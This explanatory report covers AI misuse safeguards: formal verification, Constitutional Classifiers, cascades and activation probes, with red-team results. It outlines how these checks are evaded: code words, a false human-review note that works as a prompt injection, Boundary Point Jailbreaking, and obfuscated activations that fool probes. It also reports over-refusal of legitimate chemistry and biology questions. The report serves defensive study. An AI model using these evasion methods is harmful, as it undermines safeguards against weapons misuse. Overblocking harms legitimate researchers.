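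Customers also want agents. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that a predictor could be turned into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety condition. He believes similar guarantees can hold for such an agent. Those guarantees would need their own proof, because searching many actions for one that scores well will tend to find cases where the predictor has underestimated the harm.

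Wiblin also asked why AI companies weren't investing in the approach if it might produce more capable systems. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That should pay for a serious test of the idea, but not for a model that could rival the leading ones.

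### Machine-checked software

Proofs are already practical for ordinary software, where a specification can be as exact as "this program never writes outside its own memory". Experts used to have to write the proofs by hand, so only a few small, critical programs got them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to this work because their mistakes do little harm. A small, separate program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

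In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many other programs use. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run code on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the code, would not crash under stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq then verified the proofs. They apply to the compiled machine code, so they would also catch errors introduced by the compiler.

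Claude found bugs that years of testing had missed, fixed them and proved the new versions correct. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that a fuzz test would be unlikely to try. The proofs cover only programs that run one task at a time on one type of processor, RISC-V, in a simulated Linux environment.

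A correct proof does not protect the software surrounding the verified program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes ran fuzz tests on a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in the language Lean. The proof did not cover the software that runs Lean programs, and the tests exposed a memory error there.

Verified software can make it harder to break into the servers that hold a model's weights, or to escape from a sandbox, but it does not make the model's answers safer. A verified program for reading emails will pass a malicious instruction to the model without crashing, and the model may follow it. Even if a developer could prove that the software running the model does every multiplication correctly, the model would still produce whatever output its weights determine, including working malware.

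### How far guarantees can reach

Extending proofs to the model's behaviour would require a definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to give for a chatbot. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute for the definition may work until a powerful system starts optimising for it and finds cases where it doesn't match real harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to determine what the AI believes.

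Ammann accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, sees the case for it as inconsistent. He complains that advocates call the approach feasible because it suits closed, well-understood areas, yet important because near-future AI urgently needs guarantees. He calls it "vaporware" and wants to see a working demonstration. Omohundro replies that any approach able to withstand a powerful AI will have to use formal proof, since such an AI is likely to find and exploit every remaining weakness.

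Andrew Dickson, whose criticisms Ammann quotes, points to a similar problem with the physical world, using the Perseverance mission to Mars as an example. Engineers had guarantees that the lander's software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a transistor would not fail. Ammann replies that a world model can be cautious instead of exact, as in the reactor example, and that a monitor can switch to a backup when reality departs from the model. But caution does not make up for hazards that the modellers never considered. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), adds that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to use, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

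How hard it is to prove a DNA synthesis machine safe depends on the specification. Dickson does not expect anyone to build a provably safe one. Ammann suggests modelling whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting every sequence that might, even though this would block some useful gene therapies. She concedes that this is beyond current abilities. Omohundro would require only that the machine refuse any sequence not on a list approved by a safety board. That is far easier to prove, but the board must still work out which sequences are dangerous.

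A clever AI might also hide something harmful in a solution that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets it, so the AI can choose only whether to provide it. Few real tasks have a single correct answer, and a commenter on her post asks what share of economically valuable work would qualify.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines of code as the safer targets for verification, though even those take considerable resources. Ammann expects AI to make the work much cheaper. Dickson agrees that AI will help with proofs but thinks the harder steps are modelling the world and writing the specification.

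Results from 2026 support both of them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents produced a machine-checked proof of the theorem in under two weeks. But mathematicians had already stated the theorem precisely, and Claude could base its specifications for the 123 libraries on existing tests. There is no such starting point for proving that a model will not help anyone cause serious harm.

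## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will never help someone build a weapon, but a developer can use a second model, called a classifier, solely to check each exchange and block the dangerous ones. When attackers find a gap, the developer can retrain the classifier without changing the model it protects.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented system. In about a year, a redesign cut their running cost from roughly a quarter of the protected model's to around 1%. They stop most known jailbreaks, but an automated attack can still get past them if nobody closes the accounts it uses.

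### How Constitutional Classifiers are made

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a list of written rules called a constitution. The rules define what the classifier should catch, whereas Constitutional AI uses such a list to train the model itself. The rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, and list permitted subjects such as common medicines and school chemistry. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

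A language model without refusal training then writes requests on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases this text and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tune two language models on the results and on ordinary harmless text. One becomes the input classifier, which reads the prompt, and the other becomes the output classifier, which reads the answer. Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can cover a new threat by adding a rule and generating more text, without waiting for real attacks.

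Adding examples generated from the list of permitted subjects improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that distinguishes school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives harmless text lower scores, so the developer can set a stricter threshold without blocking more harmless exchanges.

Users see an answer appear word by word, so the output classifier cannot wait for the end. After each token *t* it estimates

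*p*_t = P(the complete answer is harmful, given its first *t* tokens)

and the software cuts the answer off as soon as *p*_t exceeds the threshold. In training, the researchers first compare every *p*_t with the label of the complete answer. They then gradually shift to comparing the highest *p*_t so far, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer and no later score can undo that.

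If a classifier stops an answer midway, the user may already have read something useful. The researchers checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, and in 117 of them (1.17%), the part before the cut-off contained harmful information.

The researchers first limited how many false alarms they would accept. Under one limit, refusals in ordinary multi-turn conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. They then picked the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits, so the published catch rate depends on the limits.

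### Results in 2025

Anthropic's main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues explain why with a simple model of a project whose steps must all succeed. They assume that a novice completes each step 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. Judging generously from their best red-teamer, they assume that an attacker gets full instructions from the guarded model for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. Compared with someone using an unguarded model, the novice's chance of finishing *N* steps falls by a factor of

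(0.95 / 0.77)^*N*

which is about 8 for ten steps and about 36,000 for fifty. The steps are not really independent, and a novice can ask follow-up questions to recover from a mistake, so Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. It does show why partial protection could matter a great deal for a long project. A universal jailbreak would remove that protection from every step at once.

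In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single jailbreak got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

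Anthropic tested an improved version, trained only on chemical weapons, on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. The 3,000-hour test used a different version, so no single system had both withstood that test and added so few refusals.

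In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had some advantages they would lack in practice. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

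The classifiers added far more protection than refusal training did. On a sample of prompts from the first test, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even for the unprotected model, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer very useful.

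### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The two classifiers shared a weakness because the output classifier did not receive the prompt. An attacker could define code words in the prompt, and an answer about "food flavourings" would then look harmless on its own. An attacker could also scatter a request through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble it, which made the request hard for the input classifier to detect.

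Government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found several such gaps, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure the whole system instead of patching the single flaw. They also found that a false note claiming that a human had reviewed the exchange could get the exchange past an early classifier. That attack is a form of prompt injection, and it works because the classifier is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text.

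*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in small batches alongside the prompt. An ordinary input classifier did this well without special training. The new design used 50% more computing power because a larger model now checked every answer.

### Making the checks cheaper

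To reduce the computation needed, the researchers used a cascade, as O'Brien and colleagues did when filtering training data. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. It needs to be sensitive because any attack it misses never reaches the larger classifier.

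The average cost of checking an exchange is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of exchanges that reach the second. In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so further savings had to come from the first stage.

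The final system therefore replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reads activations that the protected model has already computed and needs almost no extra compute. The probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the cascade's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, one of the company's larger models.

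For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An attacker therefore has to lower the combined score, and fooling the larger classifier may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and the classifier's mistakes tended to overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers of different sizes. Less overlap lets the pair catch more attacks, because one can flag those the other misses.

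### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack each system in turn. They counted a serious vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last two columns of the table add the rate per million queries and its 95% interval, calculated from the published counts.

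| System | Relative cost | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

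The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate per query, in which case the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The upper limit is the rate at which so low a count would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. For the final system, with one vulnerability, this means solving

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025

for λ, the expected number of vulnerabilities. The solution is about 5.6, and 5.6 in 198,000 queries is about 28 per million. The lower limit works the same way in the other direction.

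All four intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. If the final system were as weak as the first, its 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems all read the answer together with the prompt. Pooled, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence for the redesign. If they were no better than the first system, a split at least this favourable to them would occur a little under 5% of the time. Reading the prompt and answer together probably helps, but these counts are not enough to tell which of the three newer designs is the most secure.

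The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because the tests differed in more than the classifier. The systems protected three different Claude models. For the last two, Anthropic also replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Vulnerabilities also tend to cluster, since one skilled person who finds a weakness may find several variants of it. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-classifier cascade, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

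The differences in compute are much clearer, since a gap between 150 and 3.5 cannot be due to chance. Newer models and better engineering explain part of that gap. The cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and the updated large classifier alone accounts for a factor of three.

Progress on refusals is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the researchers' own rebuilt version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It includes any flagged requests that really were harmful, so the false positive rate may be slightly lower.

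### The automated attack of February 2026

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks. It needs no inside knowledge of the classifier, only whether each query was blocked. UK AISI reports that beating Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. On unseen questions about biological misuse, the guarded model's answers scored 0% for harmful technical detail without the attack. They averaged 25.5% with the attack, and 68% when some further prompting was added.

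The attack also worked on the input classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5, where it took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210. The two companies built their classifiers separately, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to Anthropic's design.

The low price excludes most of the effort. The institute's researchers spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. The institute's researchers also used accounts that were exempt from bans. The attack triggers many blocks while it searches, which would probably get an ordinary account banned long before the attack succeeded. They also used a separate, human-made jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, which they regard as the easier part.

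These conditions make the attack much harder for the amateurs whom the classifiers are mainly meant to stop. They are less of an obstacle to a well-funded group. Once someone has working software, each further attack costs only hundreds of dollars, and the resulting jailbreak works on questions that weren't used to find it.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on the classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. The system with the probe, the final one in the table, began its trial run four days later, so it was probably not the version tested. The result therefore does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues' finding that no red-teamer had a universal jailbreak for that system.

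Later classifiers did not solve the problem. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack at Anthropic and scored the exchanges with the latest classifier in service. Between 92% and 100% got through, depending on which of three Claude models produced the answers. The test had only 25 harmful prompts, so 92% means 23 of them, but even the lowest plausible rate would be far too high. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study hardly ever got through, so a static test with those alone would have made the classifier look almost perfect.

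The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such attacks. It advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately, since an attack would trigger far more blocks than ordinary use. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 660,000 ordinary queries would produce about 330 blocks, while an attack of the same size would produce 66,000 even if only a tenth of its queries were blocked. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, for example 1,000 accounts sending 660 each, so a developer also has to recognise that the accounts are linked. According to UK AISI, both companies have since added measures against this particular attack.

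### How OpenAI's and Google's classifiers differ

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a harmful exchange. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by NeuralTrust, a security company, the GPT-5.6 version uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A reasoning model trained on OpenAI's safety rules then examines them.

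A classifier for topics is simpler to build because it does not have to judge intent. It should also be hard to fool with an innocent explanation, since the explanation does not change the topic. But it sends every legitimate conversation about virology to the second stage, which uses more computation, and an attacker who disguises the subject may never reach that stage. Anthropic's first stage has to judge intent, which is harder, but it can ignore most ordinary science.

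With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations, so the two companies' designs are now more alike. According to NeuralTrust, these classifiers can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. If that check clears the answer, a false alarm causes only a short delay for the user.

The companies also differ in what they count as failure. Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because a novice building a weapon would probably need repeated help, which frequent refusals or a ban would interrupt. In an early test on tasks related to new kinds of biological threat, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5% of the important prompts that red-teamers wrote. If the misses were random, a persistent user would get about one prompt in 15 through,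 and the safeguards would catch the other 14. That is tolerable if OpenAI acts on the prompts it catches, but much less so if the user can keep opening new accounts.

A model's trained refusals can leave many dangerous prompts for classifiers to catch. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for that assessment, so blocking the remaining high-risk prompts, roughly a third, would have depended on those filters. The best systems on the same test refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with outside filters.

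For ordinary harms, Google leaves more of the decision to its customers. As of 2025, companies building on its Gemini models could choose how strictly to filter harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, while protections against the worst material, such as child abuse, stayed on. Adjustable filters are useful because a publisher of crime novels and a children's app need different settings. These filters blocked content based on how likely it was to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. That would work badly for weapons of mass destruction, because an exchange with only a modest chance of being dangerous may still be worth blocking.

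### The cost to legitimate researchers

An average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often scientists are refused, because false alarms concentrate on the subjects the classifiers screen for. If 1% of a service's queries concerned advanced chemistry or biology and all the false alarms fell on them, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% would be a rate of 5% for those queries.

The 2025 classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic, but blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. If each question independently had a 3.4% chance of being blocked, a chemist who asked 20 a day would have at least one blocked on about half of all days. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, compared with 1.5% of the easier ones in MMLU.

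Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited expertise. A small model may have too little knowledge of chemistry to classify a difficult question as harmless. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests the problem will shrink as models improve. A cascade makes larger classifiers practical because they process only a fraction of the traffic.

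The newest design may have brought some of the problem back, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did. In the final system the larger classifier provides a second check, but it cannot simply overrule the probe, because the probe's score has slightly more weight. The published 0.05% covers all users together, so it does not measure how often the system blocks working biologists.

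A false alarm can be more disruptive when it stops an agent than when it blocks a chat message, which the user can rephrase in seconds. An agent that stops after several hours may leave a task half done. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to security.

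Monitoring across interactions can make matters worse for the same people. In a month of 600 questions, the 2025 classifiers would have flagged a chemist about 20 times and an average user about twice. A system that counts flags would therefore mark the chemist as suspicious. An automated attack produces far more blocks than either user, so a high limit could stop such attacks without affecting the chemist. But it would also miss a patient human attacker who asks no more questions than a busy chemist.

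## Probes that read the model's internal activations

A probe, like the one in Anthropic's cascade, classifies an exchange using the activations of the model it protects. That model has already done most of the work of interpreting the exchange in order to answer, whereas a text classifier has to interpret it from scratch. Good probes catch nearly as many known attacks as a separate language model does, with almost no extra computation. But attackers who get feedback on their attempts can learn to fool a probe, and a model trained against a fixed probe can learn to evade it without behaving any better.

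### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the activation for one token, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a fixed offset, and σ again converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The total before conversion is the token's score. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, with

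*x* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and *b* = −1

The score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% probability of harm. A token with the activation (0.5, 1, 1) would score −0.75, which gives a probability of 32%. At a 50% threshold, the probe would flag only the first of these tokens.

To train a probe, developers run the model on text they have labelled harmful or harmless and adjust *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels. The model does not change. The method works because models tend to represent many concepts as directions in their activations, so a weighted sum can measure how strongly a concept is present.

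A real activation has thousands of numbers, and a probe can read every layer at once. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation required for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per number, so it uses 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

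### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Anthropic's probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the labels in its training data apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. During the lesson, the probe receives identical activations with opposite labels. Standard training minimises the average loss over both,

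−½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. The probe would therefore learn to be fairly suspicious of an ordinary chemistry lesson.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first was to average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger a block. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probability falls from over 99.9% to about 20%. In live use they replaced this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then has to store only one number between tokens.

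They also changed how much each position in an exchange counts towards the loss. If *z*_t is the averaged score at position *t*, its weight is

weight_t = exp(*z*_t) / Σ exp(*z*_s)

where the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange. Positions with high scores, where the probe is most confident of harm, dominate the total. Consider an exchange with only three positions, which score −3, −3 and 3. The last position gets 99.5% of the weight, and the loss changes as follows.

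| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful (the probe flags it at the end) | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless (the probe raises a false alarm) | 1.05 | 3.03 |

Equal weights heavily penalize the probe for correctly treating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. The new weights almost remove that penalty. They also triple the penalty for the false alarm, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

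The researchers tested these changes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and the two together reduced it most. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over much shorter or longer stretches. The new weighting also worked better than the method from the 2025 classifiers, which gradually shifts the training towards the highest score so far. One drawback of that method is that the probe ends up learning from only one position in each exchange.

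Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe that read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and more often against probes that read fewer. The full probe outperformed the smallest of Anthropic's text classifiers and almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This was a static test, so the red-teaming of the complete system is better evidence of how the probe holds up under attack.

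### Why probes and text classifiers make different mistakes

Anthropic's probe and text classifiers make relatively few of the same mistakes, so they work well together. In the same static test, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, while using about a hundredth of the computing power.

The probe and the text classifiers learned from the same kind of exchanges, so their mistakes probably differ because the probe reads activations and the classifiers read text. If a user writes a request in cipher, a small text classifier may fail to decode it. The protected model has to decode the request to answer it, and its activations may then resemble those for the same request in plain English. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study that found that probes defend better against ciphers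 than separate language models do. However, an attack that distorts the protected model's activations can mislead the probe and may not affect a text classifier, which is a separate model that computes its own activations.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wanted a probe that would still work on kinds of input missing from its training data, especially very long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several whole programs, and an attacker can put a short request anywhere in that text.

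The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. The probes read a single layer halfway through the model. For the tests, the researchers made very long prompts by placing a request before, after or between collections of public code. They also applied publicly known jailbreaks to attack prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise other attacks as stories. A disguised prompt counted as an attack only if the answer it produced was still harmful.

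The researchers compared designs using a weighted average of their error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. An extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. The weighting reflects how rare real attacks are, but it also favours thresholds that let more attacks through.

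The main probe designs differ in how they combine token scores into a score for the whole prompt. The mean linear probe averages them. If 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,980 tokens in a prompt score −1 each, the average is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 the prompt would score without the harmful tokens.

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σ exp(*q* · *y*_j) (*v* · *y*_j) / Σ exp(*q* · *y*_j)

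Here *y*_j is the activation for token *j* after a small neural network has processed it, *v* measures how harmful the token looks, and *q* determines how much weight the token gets. The probe has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their scores. This works well for short prompts but less well for long ones. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful tokens receive 75% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they receive only 0.3%, because there are so many more ordinary tokens.

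The MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by using only the highest-scoring token for each head. But the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high by chance. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A short request still stands out wherever it appears, but one odd token has less influence.

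The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at one similar to MultiMax. The table gives the main results in per cent.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed, very long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, automated red-teaming | Weighted error |
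|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
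| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The mean linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, the attention probe missed 88%, and the rolling-window probe missed only 3%. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe was trained only on short prompts, so it is much easier to retrain when a new threat appears.

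The selected probe missed 42% of the automated red-teaming prompts, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the probe raised more false alarms on ordinary traffic. But it caught more known jailbreaks than Flash and more attacks in very long prompts. The linear probe that uses the highest running average missed fewer red-teaming prompts than any other method in the table, but it flagged one in seven very long harmless prompts.

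The table is somewhat unfair to linear probes because the researchers set up their training for larger designs. In a separate comparison on public data, their linear probe did clearly worse than one from earlier work. On that data, where the training and test examples were alike, an ordinary attention probe did as well as AlphaEvolve's designs. The newer designs are mainly useful when real prompts differ from the training data.

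The best results came from a cascade. The probe passed prompts with low scores, flagged those with very high scores, and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This produced fewer weighted errors than Flash or the probe alone. A cascade that sent fewer prompts to Flash still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, which checks every flagged exchange a second time, this one doesn't recheck the highest-scoring prompts. That saves computing power but leaves any false alarms among them uncorrected.

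The margins of error are wide, and Kramár and colleagues could not show that the selected probe was better than AlphaEvolve's. They studied only prompts, so their results do not show how well the designs would work on half-finished answers. They suspect that mislabelled examples caused some of the errors. Most importantly, they say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

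### Probes in deployed models

Google used these findings when it added probes against cyber misuse to the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, which cover two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, and focus on sensitive subjects.

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The figure covers all the safeguards together, so the contribution of the activation classifiers is unknown. It also includes blocked activity that may not have been harmful. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which makes false alarms less disruptive without giving attackers access to the strongest model.

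According to OpenAI, the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra build on those for GPT-5.6 and are better at taking several conversations into account. That helps because a single exchange may look harmless in the activations as well as in the text, which is a basic limit of probes.

### Fooling a probe

Probes usually detect ordinary jailbreaks. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) trained probes on plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks, then tested them on successful jailbreaks of the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. With false positives limited to 1%, the better probes usually caught at least 90% of the jailbreaks.

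The results were very different when the attack also aimed to lower the probe's score. The attacker then looks for an input that minimises

loss = *L*(behaviour) + λ × *L*(probe)

where *L*(behaviour) is low if the model gives the harmful answer, *L*(probe) is low if the probe sees nothing wrong, and λ sets the balance between them. With white-box access, the researchers could feed numbers directly into the network instead of words. Their attacks often cut the share that a probe caught from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the harmful requests still succeeded. An attack on one kind of probe often fooled others as well, so keeping the design secret offers only limited protection.

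Someone who has the weights can run the model without the probe, so this white-box attack is not the main practical threat. It matters more as evidence that harmful answers do not all share one recognisable pattern in the activations. If they did, no attack could hide the pattern and still get the answer. Bailey and colleagues also let the attacker and the defender take turns. Each round, the defender retrained the probe on all previous attacks and learned to catch every one of them, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker was still finding new attacks that worked.

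Attackers who had to use real text did less well. They could see the model's and the probe's scores, which ordinary users of a commercial service cannot, and they had to search separately for each request. A search for a single text that would work for many requests failed. Later automated attacks did find such texts for ordinary classifiers, so a better search might succeed here too.

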